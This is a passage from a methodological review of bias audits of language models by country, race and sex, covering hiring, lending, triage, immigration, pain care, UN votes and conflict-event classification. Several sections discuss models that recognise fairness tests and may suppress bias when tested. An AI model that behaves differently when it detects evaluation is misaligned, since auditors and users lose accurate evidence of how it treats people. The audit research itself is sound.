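Chawla and colleagues point out that no country comes out highest or lowest with every model. They say this pattern and the small differences suggest "no systematic disadvantage to any particular country".

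The observation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. A bank that scores its customers will probably use one model, so its customers are exposed to that model's bias regardless of the other seven. If one model always scored Chinese investors too low and another always scored them too high, both would be biased, even though their average might not be. Here, pooling the eight models shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest countries to about 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o alone.

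The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are difficult to explain if the model treated all countries equally. Its average scores for nine of the countries lie within 0.23 points of each other, and Australia's is 0.43 points below the lowest of them. Australia came last among cautious, moderate and aggressive investors. When each of these groups is split by gender, with different names for the men and women, Australia came last in five of the six comparisons. If names and countries had no effect, the chance of any country coming last this consistently in any of the eight models would be below 1%.

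GPT-4o scored China lowest in two of the three bands and joint second-lowest in the third. In the moderate band, Chinese investors averaged 10.72, while investors from the other nine countries averaged between 11.50 and 12.32. The correct average was 10, so China's was the most accurate.

The models also agree with each other more than the conclusion implies. Nigeria has the highest average in five of the eight models. If the models ranked the countries at random and independently, some country would come first that often about 0.4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because some of the models are closely related and all of them were given the same four names for each country. The Nigerian names, or something else about those profiles, could explain the pattern.

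None of this shows a large harm. It isn't clear which country fares worst, because a score that is too high could steer someone into risky investments and one that is too low could make their savings grow too slowly. All eight models also overrated the risk tolerance of the most cautious investors, by 7 to 13 points on average, which matters far more than a one-point gap between countries. Chawla and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the country averages, and their list of countries includes Canada where their tables have the United States. Their data are a reason to test particular models further, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with more Australian names, but do not show that any model is free of bias.

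### Opposite effects across languages and situations

Pooling results across languages or situations can hide differences, as pooling models can. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested religion, gender and race rather than nationality, but pooling could hide differences in a country audit too. The study gave eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, transcripts of invented emergency calls in English and Mandarin. The models chose one of five priority levels, from no police response to immediate dispatch of specialists.

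Each of the fifteen scenarios had two versions. For religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. For race, one described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. For gender, one had a man where the other had a woman. With 30 runs of each version, there were 19,800 outputs in total. The table shows the average absolute difference between the two versions, in priority levels.

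| Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the effect of race was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that language hardly matters. The effects mostly pointed the same way in both languages. Averaged over the models, nine scenarios shifted in the same direction, three shifted in opposite directions, and three did not shift.

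The direction of the effect reversed between scenarios. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. When a man loitered near a monument, similar signs lowered it by 0.233 in English and 0.261 in Mandarin. The average effect across the two scenarios was +0.08 in English and −0.02 in Mandarin. The drop in the monument scenario came mostly from a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin, while most of the others barely changed it.

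Guey and colleagues also found that the cues mattered mainly when the right answer was unclear. The average shift was 0.015 levels in six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and 0.207 levels in nine more ambiguous scenarios, such as loitering or an abandoned bag. An auditor can therefore get a small gap from a biased model by filling the test with easy cases. A country audit needs to include some prompts on which careful people could disagree and report their results separately from those for the easy prompts.

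The race and religion tests add a cue instead of swapping one for another. "A Black man" specifies race, but it also gives the police more of a description than "a man" does. A control such as "a tall man" would separate the two effects. The p-values are also probably too small. The team ran the models at temperature zero and used each of ten pairs of opening and closing phrases three times, so the 30 runs are closer to ten independent ones.

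*From Language to Country to Valence* reports a similar crossover. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, filled blanks in 12,000 Reddit posts by choosing between a stereotype and its opposite, ten times for each post. The score is 0 if the ten choices split evenly and 1 if they are all the same. The averages were nearly equal, at 0.319 for German and 0.315 for Spanish, but Spanish was 0.025 higher on gender, while German was 0.018 higher on race and 0.020 higher on religion. All six models showed the same pattern.

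The German and Spanish posts are different texts, so this is not a swap experiment, and the crossover may come from what people on each forum write about. The same applies to the study's comparison of countries, in which posts from Australian forums scored 0.279 and posts from Canadian forums scored 0.220. The score also ignores direction, so a model that always rejected the stereotype and one that always chose it would both score 1. A model that chose at random would average about 0.246, because ten such choices seldom split evenly.

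### Stating a nationality or implying it

An auditor can state a person's nationality or imply it with a name, and the choice affects models differently. Salnikov and colleagues showed models opposing views, first without saying which country held which, then with correct labels. In disputes between Britain and the United States, GPT-4o mini chose the American view in 76% of answers without labels and 91% with them. With Qwen2.5 72B, the labels raised the share of answers that called both views equally correct from 9% to 73%. Each percentage comes from only 33 answers, but the change in Qwen is too large to be noise alone. A model that becomes more cautious when countries are named could look even-handed in an audit with explicit labels and still favour one side without them.

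Pelosio and colleagues found less bias when names only implied a nationality than when the nationality was stated. If the caution described above were general, they would have found more. Their bias score multiplies how often a model is wrong by how strongly its wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. On questions where the right answer was "Unknown", replacing nationalities with first names cut the score from 0.035 to 0.006 for GPT-4o and from 0.290 to 0.091 for Claude Haiku.

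Claude Haiku's score fell when questions gave only names instead of stating a nationality, even though its error rate changed little, from 62% with nationalities to 59% with names. The share of its wrong answers that matched the stereotype fell more, from about 73% to 58%.

There are two possible explanations for this. The model may connect "Santhosh" with India and still apply the stereotype less often, or it may not connect the name with India at all, in which case the test reveals little about how the model treats Indians. An auditor could find out by first asking the model to guess the nationality behind each name, then analysing the names it recognises separately.

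Some effects may also come from a particular name. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike mostly had the same or similar first names, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. Pelosio and colleagues used ten names for each nationality and Chawla and colleagues only four, so a few unusual names could shift a country's average. With more names, an auditor can report how much the results vary between names from the same country.

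### Groups within a country

A country's average also depends on whose names the auditor picks. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied hiring committees in which several copies of a language model play roles such as recruiter and human-resources director. They gave the committees real, anonymised CVs with added names and details from 25 ethnic, regional or other identity groups in twelve countries. Each CV appeared in 30 versions with different combinations of group, gender, university and other details, so the comparisons are more like a randomised trial than a strict swap.

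The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini when the job was HR manager.

| Comparison | Who had the higher hire rate | Difference | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and main minority, all countries | Minority | 1.1 points | 3,547 and 1,645 |
| Britain, White and Black | Black | 12.9 points | 145 and 159 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba and Hausa | Hausa | 11.1 points | 175 and 165 |
| New Zealand, Pakeha (European) and Maori | Pakeha | 4.5 points | 247 and 232 |

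The pooled difference of 1.1 points suggests that group membership hardly matters, but it averages larger differences that run in both directions.

These larger differences are uncertain. Whatever the overall hire rate, the standard error of the British difference is at most 5.7 points if the cases are independent, so 12.9 points is more than two standard errors. The New Zealand difference could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues also made about a hundred such comparisons across several models and jobs without correcting for their number, and chance alone would make about five of them significant at the 5% level. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the same job, White British candidates had the higher hire rate, by 1.6 points. The British and Nigerian results justify a larger test of those groups, but they don't yet establish a bias.

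An auditor who counts only hiring decisions can also miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. The GPT committees asked for extra checks on 35.7% of Black British candidates and 30.5% of White British ones.

For the ten-country audit, the choice of names could matter as much as the choice of countries. If the Nigerian result is real, an auditor who represented Nigeria with only Yoruba names could get a hire rate 11 points lower than one who used only Hausa names. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between countries that such an audit is meant to detect. The auditor should draw names from several groups in each country, in stated proportions, and report results for each group as well as the country average. Even the list used by Zhao and colleagues includes only Han names for China and treats Germany, Brazil and Argentina as single groups, so their study cannot measure differences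 within those four countries.

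## Experiments that found no group difference, and how much they rule out

Many experiments find no significant difference between groups. Such a result rules out only differences large enough for the experiment to detect reliably, and few studies measure how large that is. Most of those that do compare groups by race and sex in American settings, so auditors comparing countries can use their methods but not their findings.

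### Nationality in immigration decisions

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had two long-superseded OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play a US immigration officer. Each model saw 10,000 pairs of invented applicants and picked one from each pair. The applicants varied at random in nine attributes, including education, English ability, job plans and country of origin. The design came from an earlier survey in which Americans made the same kind of choice.

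The two applicants in a pair usually differ in several ways, unlike in a swap experiment. But because the country is assigned at random, applicants from each country have similar qualifications on average, and a statistical model can separate the effect of the country from the effects of the other differences. Mao and Zhao compared each country with India. The table converts their estimates into how often an applicant from each country would win against an otherwise identical applicant from India. A dagger marks estimates that differ significantly from 50%.

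| Country | Americans | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55%† | 61%† | 57%† |
| France | 52% | 57%† | 48% |
| Poland | 53% | 58%† | 58%† |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44%† |
| Philippines | 52% | 49% | 54% |
| China | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| Sudan | 42%† | 48% | 58%† |
| Somalia | 43%† | 46% | 53% |
| Iraq | 35%† | 48% | 59%† |

Mao and Zhao report that the estimates for most countries were not significant, and they take this to suggest that nationality was not a major factor. Most estimates were not significant for GPT-3.5 (six of nine), but most were significant for GPT-4 (five of nine).

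The number of significant differences also depends on which country is the baseline. GPT-4 treated Mexicans worst. If Mexico were the baseline, about seven of the other nine countries would differ from it significantly, assuming similar standard errors. GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Mexican about 65% of the time.

A model can have a sizeable preference even when the estimate is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for how often GPT-3.5 chooses the Somali over the Indian runs from 41% to 50%, so the model may treat the two alike or may choose the Indian 59% of the time. The experiment could reliably detect a preference only if the model chose one country at least 57% or 58% of the time, approximately, in comparisons that would otherwise split evenly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in claims that compressing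 a model does no harm.

In most real pairs of applicants, nationality would matter less than these percentages suggest. Other things being equal, GPT-4 would choose an applicant with a job contract over one who planned to look for work about 99% of the time, so nationality would decide only close cases.

The same data rule out some effects. Americans would choose an Iraqi over an identical Indian only 35% of the time. The intervals are 43% to 53% for GPT-3.5 and 53% to 64% for GPT-4, so neither model penalised Iraqis as heavily as Americans did. For Somalis, the American figure of 43% falls inside GPT-3.5's interval, so Mao and Zhao's conclusion that the models did not share this human bias is less secure for them.

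Mao and Zhao also asked the models about their preferences. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, although its choices had favoured Iraqis and Sudanese. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's account of how it treats countries.

A null result for one model also may not hold for another. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reran this survey and five others, using later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to simulate the original respondents. Many of the estimated effects varied more between models than sampling error would explain.

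### A null result with no room for a difference

Some experiments find no gap because every answer is the same. In a pilot for *Need or Reputation?*, five models played a professor who received an emailed request for a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV. They approved every request, whatever country it came from.

AlDahoul and colleagues then made the models choose between two requesters. The three large models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the person from the Global South between 75% and 87% of the time, averaged over both orders of the names. Two small open models, Gemma and Llama, did so only 15% and 30% of the time. The large models' preference mostly followed national income and was weak or absent when both countries were equally rich.

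The pilot result is still relevant to a professor who can help everyone. But an auditor who took it as evidence that the models had no preference between countries would be badly wrong about cases where only one person can have the resource.

### The aid requests that prompted a larger test

Audits of race and sex often disagree, even about the same model. Lukk (2026) argued in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signalled the claimant's race and sex. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

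In ratings, the models favoured Black claimants over White claimants by 0.09 points, and Hispanic and Asian claimants by slightly less. In rankings, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants but treated Black and White claimants about the same. These effects are tiny, but an auditor would report a bias in favour of Asian claimants using only ratings and a bias against them using only rankings.

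Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. A transparent prompt repeated one request under several names, while a disguised prompt gave each name a different request. When the names differed by race, the typical model split the money equally in every transparent prompt but in only 2% of disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones.

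Chance could account for part of that rise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring direction. An equal split leaves no random differences to count, but the disguised prompts contain requests of varying appeal, which can create them. Both gaps are also small compared with the effect of the claimant's story. People whose troubles had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had caused their own.

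### Bounding the difference in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve invented profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and presented each one under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: three proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated a single profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed.

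The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and question format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The study's main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the treatment of Black job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. No reversal appeared, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17 standard deviations. That range includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so this result alone would rule out very little.

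The equivalence tests are much better evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins in advance, equal to Lukk's published effects of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The table shows the results for Black and White applicants. The second column gives the smallest true difference each part of the study would detect 80% of the time.

| Format and field | Minimum detectable effect | Margin | Does the study rule out a difference as large as the margin? |
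|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring (first sample) | 0.251 positions | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, hiring (with extra data) | 0.074 positions | 0.067 | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | No |

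The first hiring sample turned out to be too small, so the researchers ran 600 more sets of four applicants through each model. The combined data show that any difference in ranking is below 0.052 positions in either direction.

Collecting more data after an inconclusive result can bias a test, because a researcher could keep collecting until the result is the one they want. That is unlikely to explain this result, because the new data alone give a bound of about 0.055 positions, which is also inside the margin.

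Vohra and Ravikiran did not collect extra rankings for lending or triage, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could exist in either without the study detecting it. If the models treat the groups identically, the study would need roughly four times as much data for lending and thirteen times as much for triage to have an 80% chance of ruling out a penalty of that size.

Even in the hiring result, the tight bound covers only Black applicants, while the ranking penalty Lukk found was for Asian claimants.

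The ratings also show that a difference within the margin need not be zero. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (interval 0.016 to 0.074). Neither difference remained significant after correction, but together they suggest a small advantage, about half the size of the one Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe the hiring advantage as below the correction threshold, not as zero.

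The groups differed even less in the yes-or-no decisions. Models shortlisted 56% of job applicants overall, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be almost 3 points. The interval is so narrow because a model nearly always made the same decision about a profile whatever the name. With only twelve profiles per field, the experiment may have included few borderline profiles, where a name is most likely to matter.

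### Planting a known difference

Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial differences of four sizes to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis could find them.

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted differences but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The published effects in dispute are all below 0.10, so these results do little to show that the study could have detected effects that small. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this and put more weight on the equivalence tests.

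A planted control can also show that a decision rule is too strict. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether models do better on the published form of a benchmark's questions, tested its own rule this way. With 200 questions from a school mathematics benchmark, an ordinary confidence interval detected a planted ten-point advantage in 96% of simulated audits. The stricter, preregistered rule detected it in only 5%, so a null result under that rule would have been almost no evidence against an advantage of that size.

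Adding an artificial difference to a model's answers tests whether the statistical analysis can detect it, but not whether the prompts can reveal bias in the model. If the model behaves better because it recognises a test, the auditor will still recover the added difference. To test the prompts too, an auditor could introduce bias before the model answers, for example by secretly instructing a copy of the model to distrust one country.

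As a further check, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. The rating advantage for Black claimants and the ranking penalty for Asian claimants pointed in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about aid requests, or Lukk's result may be partly due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, and suggest that forcing models to rank equal claimants one above another may have caused part of the original reversal.

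### List order and recognisable tests

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This gain was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. List order mattered at least roughly as much as any group label, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

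The effect was far larger for the small Llama model in *Need or Reputation?*. In the typical setting, it chose the person from the Global South about 5% of the time when that person came second and 52% when that person came first. If an auditor lists countries alphabetically, such an effect could look like a preference for Albania over Zambia, or hide a real preference for Zambia. Both studies avoided this problem by varying the order.

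The models' ability to recognize a fairness test is harder to deal with. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models identified every transparent prompt as a fairness test when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of those prompts when answering in their own words.

However, the list of options partly suggested the answer. When models chose from the list, they labeled 70% of disguised prompts as fairness tests, but also 74% of placebo prompts, which compared no groups. When they described the prompts in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised ones fairness tests, so the disguise appears to have worked.

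A model that recognises a fairness test might suppress a bias it would otherwise show. The equal splits in Lukk's experiment fit this explanation, and Lukk noted that models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the claimants' troubles differed. But models could treat causes and names differently without recognising a test, because the cause is relevant to who deserves help and a name isn't.

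Vohra and Ravikiran added a more informative comparison, in which otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these too, so they may give equal ranks to any applications with no relevant difference. But the models also described 89% of these prompts as fairness tests, so the ties may instead be a response to being tested. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

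If an auditor puts ten countries' names on copies of one application and shows the model all ten, the model will probably rank them equally. These ties don't show how the model ranks applicants whose qualifications differ. Prompts that disguise the comparison are more useful, provided that each country appears equally often with strong and weak applications.

Even careful researchers can accidentally give one group weaker applications than another. In a small test of reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found that Black applicants scored 0.32 points below White applicants, but the schedule had happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. Comparing scores on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points. The opposite mistake, pairing a disfavoured country with stronger applications, would hide a real difference.

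### Two null results about pain

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026, tested whether models repeat a well-documented human pattern in which minority patients receive less treatment for pain. In the first study, Young and Matthews gave four small open models six invented cases, including a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each patient appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, with identity either stated or implied by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

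Neither outcome differed significantly between White men and any other group after correction, but the null result for pain ratings is much stronger. The data ruled out differences of more than one point in pain ratings. For strong opioids, the intervals reached −25 and +20 percentage points, so the data could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Young and Matthews call the opioid result an absence of evidence.

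Six cases were too few to produce a significant result. If each case counts as one observation, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, which would not remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. Changing the patient's identity also changed the opioid decision about as often as rerunning the same prompt did. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that such a result is uninformative, not evidence of no effect.

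The pain ratings look more convincing, but the one-point equivalence margin is generous. Young and Matthews chose it because it is half the change that is clinically meaningful for patients with chronic pain, and they added the equivalence tests only after a review of their first draft. One model, Llama 3.2, gave each case a fixed rating regardless of who the patient was, so its null result is not very informative. In a pilot that included the patient's own pain rating, two of the models copied that number every time.

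The second study was much stronger. It covered 24 configurations of 17 models, and 17 of those configurations also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. On those cases, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point, so the conclusion no longer depended on the generous margin.

The results for opioid decisions were again less certain. Of 238 comparisons, 229 were equivalent within 10 percentage points, and all were equivalent within about 16. In nine of the 17 configurations, the model offered opioids to at least 95% of White men, so no other group could be offered them much more often. But even in the other eight, 106 of 112 comparisons were equivalent within 10 points.

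None of the study's 1,386 comparisons survived a correction that treated them all as one set. When Young and Matthews corrected separately for each configuration and outcome, six survived, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered opioids to Black men 10 points more often than to White men, a difference that would matter to a hospital using the model.

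When names implied patients' identities, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but this pattern may have come from a single name. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than those for patients called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than those for patients called Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only one name for the baseline country could easily report or miss a difference because of that name.

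### How a country audit could produce an informative null

An auditor comparing countries would have to choose a margin before seeing the results. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margin on published effects, which suits a test of whether an earlier finding holds up. Deciding whether to use a model requires a margin based on harm, such as the largest acceptable difference in visa delays.

The auditor should state the minimum detectable effect next to the result. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives a similar limit for tests that look for bias in a model's internal activity. Below a certain signal strength, no result can show whether bias is absent or the audit was too small to detect it.

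An auditor could check how little the ten-country audit can detect by adding a known gap to the data. If the auditor flagged eight more of one country's 200 outputs, creating a 4-point penalty, an ordinary significance test would usually miss it. Doing this check first would show the auditor why a non-significant result shouldn't be taken as reassurance.

The audit also needs more than one question format, since approvals, ratings and forced choices can give different results. In any format, the average score can miss unequal standards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no overall penalty for European women, but the model weighed their qualifications differently from those of other candidates.

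Some null results still rule out large gaps, even though a smaller bias might remain. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. In 229 of their 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the data rule out a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran rule out all but very small differences in ratings between Black and White applicants. These results give good reason to believe that the tested models do not heavily penalise the tested groups in short English prompts of this kind.

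A null result for one model generation is weak evidence about the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations.

A finding of no difference by race doesn't show that there is none by nationality. Elbouanani and colleagues found consistent differences between countries, and the large models in *Need or Reputation?* showed strong nationality preferences when they had to choose. The effect of national origin is also harder to bound. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, the comparisons for French, Han Chinese and Kurdish names were among those that failed the equivalence test even at the wider margin.

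## Checks against outside records and against the scorer's own errors

Equal scores are the right target when an auditor changes only the country's name in a sentence, but they may be the wrong target when the outputs concern real events or real people. Suppose the true risk is 5% in Country A and 15% in Country B. Accurate scores would differ by 10 percentage points. A model that scores both countries at 10% shows no gap, but it overstates the risk in A and understates it in B. If a lender or a border agency acts on those scores, the error penalises people from A and favours people from B.

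The error would not show up in the pooled results either. If the two countries have equal numbers of cases, 10% of all cases scored at 10% turn out badly, as the model predicted. To find the error, the auditor needs a reference baseline for each country, meaning the score that country would get from an unbiased model.

### Equal treatment or fidelity to the record

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, describe two ways to choose the baseline. One compares the model with an ideal world in which every group gets the same outcome, and the other with the world as it is, so each group has its own baseline. Their example is a model that predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries. If the statistics agree with the prediction, the model is biased by the first standard and unbiased by the second.

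Most research on bias uses the first standard, on the moral ground that people deserve equal treatment whatever group they belong to. Choi and colleagues use the second for states. They argue that states pursue their own interests, that some cooperate more than others, and that assuming they are all alike would be unrealistic.

The moral argument is strong when a score rates a person, because a loan applicant isn't responsible for how often their compatriots default. But it supports equal treatment of people in the same situation, not equal averages. If applicants from one country have lower incomes and more debt, a model that scores everyone on the same facts will give that country a worse average score. An auditor can therefore require that changing the nationality on an application not change the score, and that the scores match what later happens to applicants from each country. These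 requirements conflict only if nationality still predicts the outcome after the model has accounted for the other facts, in which case the auditor has to decide which requirement matters more.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, defend a form of fidelity for people. They want risk scores to be calibrated by group, which means that among the members of any group *g* who receive a score *r*, a share *r* should go on to have the outcome:

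P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r*

The model that scores both countries at 10% fails this test for both. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 5% of those from Country A and 15% of those from Country B.

If a model is calibrated by group, each group's average score equals its true rate, so groups with different true rates must have different average scores. Such groups also cannot have both the same spread of scores among people who will have the outcome and the same spread among people who won't. Petersen and colleagues conclude that auditors should not require risk scores to match across groups in this second way.

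But calibration alone is a weak standard. A model that scored every borrower from Country A at 5% and every borrower from Country B at 15% would be perfectly calibrated if those were the actual rates, even though it used only their nationality. Petersen and colleagues therefore also require that the model be about equally good in every group at distinguishing people who will have the outcome from people who won't.

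Fidelity also depends on the quality of the record. If officials check visitors from one country more often, they will find more visa overstays among them, and a model that matches the official figures will reproduce the effect of the extra checks.

### The Security Council benchmark

Choi and colleagues applied the fidelity standard to the five permanent, veto-holding members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Their benchmark, published in October 2026, uses 722 official records, each combining a resolution's text, the votes and the meeting transcript. They ran five tests on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 22B and Qwen3 30B, all now superseded.

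| Test | What the model does | Reference baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | Picks the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two members for each of eight Council functions | A ranking built from votes | All models rated China worse than its baseline in 6 of 8 functions, and Britain better in 6 or 7 |
| Topic rankings | Ranks the five members as contributors or worst actors on topics in seven categories | A ranking built from votes | China worse than its baseline in 6 or 7 of 7 categories, the United States better in 6 or 7 |
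| Simulated votes | Votes as a member on 66 drafts that the Council did not adopt | The member's real vote | All models made the three Western members more supportive than they were; results for China and Russia varied |
| Invented veto | Names the member most likely to have vetoed a resolution that in fact passed | Zero for every member | Russia received 37% to 89% of the blame |
| Headlines | Writes neutral headlines, which the researchers compare with supportive and opposing ones | Equally similar to both kinds | Russia closer to opposition and France closer to support in all models |

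Choi and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards opposition for China and Russia and towards support for the Western members. They stress that these leanings are directions of error, not moral judgments. The strength of the evidence depends on the baseline, and some of the five baselines are much better than others.

Of the five baselines, the one for the simulated votes is the firmest, because each country's real vote is on record. A model gets +1 for supporting a draft that the country opposed, −1 for opposing one that it supported, and half a point in either direction when one of the two votes is an abstention. Over the 66 drafts, the United States scored between +16.0 and +24.5, Britain between +13.2 and +21.3, and France between +13.5 and +19.0. China scored −30.0 with GPT-4o mini but between +4.0 and +9.2 with the other three models, which made China look more supportive than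 it was. Russia also scored −30.0 with GPT-4o mini and was close to zero with the others.

Part of the Western result may come from a general tendency to vote yes. Choi and colleagues repeated this test for ten elected members, and 38 of the 40 combinations of country and model were positive. The lean reached 0.24 points per draft for Albania, about the same as the lowest figure for the United States. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in these totals.

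The ranking baselines are the easiest to dispute. Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on experts, who disagree about which countries behave well, so they built the rankings from votes on the drafts that failed. They first had a language model pick the three Council functions most relevant to each draft, five times over. A function's weight *w* is its share of the 15 picks. They also calculated *s*, the share of drafts on that function that the country had helped to write. Apart from a small lower limit on the middle factor, each vote then adds the following to the country's score:

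- a vote in favour: 0.5 × (1 − *s*) × *w*
- an abstention: 0
- a vote against: −1 × *s* × *w*

The reasoning is that a country which votes for its own proposals is partly serving itself, and that a vote against means more in a field where the country is active. But the rule strongly favours countries that rarely propose anything. If a country helped to write 10% of the drafts, a vote in favour adds 0.45 to its score and a vote against subtracts 0.10 (before weighting), so it can oppose four drafts for every one it supports and still have a positive score. If it helped to write half of them, a vote in favour adds only 0.25 and a vote against subtracts 0.50.

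China comes first in six of the seven topic rankings, so in those six the models could only match its position or place it lower. If China owes its high position partly to having written few drafts, some of the apparent bias against it comes from the formula. Russia is last in five of the eight functions, so the models could not rank it any lower there. In the other three, all four models ranked it below its baseline. Three was therefore the highest count possible, though Choi and colleagues call the bias mild.

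Both rankings also leave out the roughly 650 resolutions that passed, and they depend on how a language model classified the subject of each draft. A sensible next step would be to recompute them with different vote scores and without the adjustment for authorship, to see which results still hold.

The invented-veto and headline tests do not really use the fidelity standard. In the veto test, a model must blame some country, so counting any blame as bias makes every model biased. Russia has used its veto far more often than Britain or France in recent decades, and an informed guesser would name it more often too. The results also vary more than the overall pattern suggests. GPT-4o mini, for example, blamed the United States 60% of the time and Russia 37%. In the headline test, the models saw how each country had voted. If Russia had opposed a draft, an accurate headline might well resemble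 the opposing ones, so zero is not obviously the right score.

### Conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon

A record of individual events allows a more direct check, because the auditor can count the errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* tested six models on events from ACLED, a project that classifies reports of political violence and protest. The sample had 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half involving state forces and half involving other groups. Four of the models were small and general-purpose. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

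All six models were more accurate for Nigeria than for Cameroon, by 0.6 to 9.8 percentage points. The difference was largest for Olmo, which correctly classified 76.0% of the Nigerian events and 66.2% of the Cameroonian ones. With samples of this size, chance could explain the differences for Gemma and AfroConfliLLAMA but is unlikely to explain those for the other four.

The study also compared state forces with non-state groups. The table shows the results for Nigeria on one label, violence against civilians. Each number is the rate for state forces minus the rate for non-state groups, in percentage points, and an asterisk marks an error gap with a p-value below 0.05.

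| Model | Events given the label | Real attacks recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* |
| Olmo | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 |

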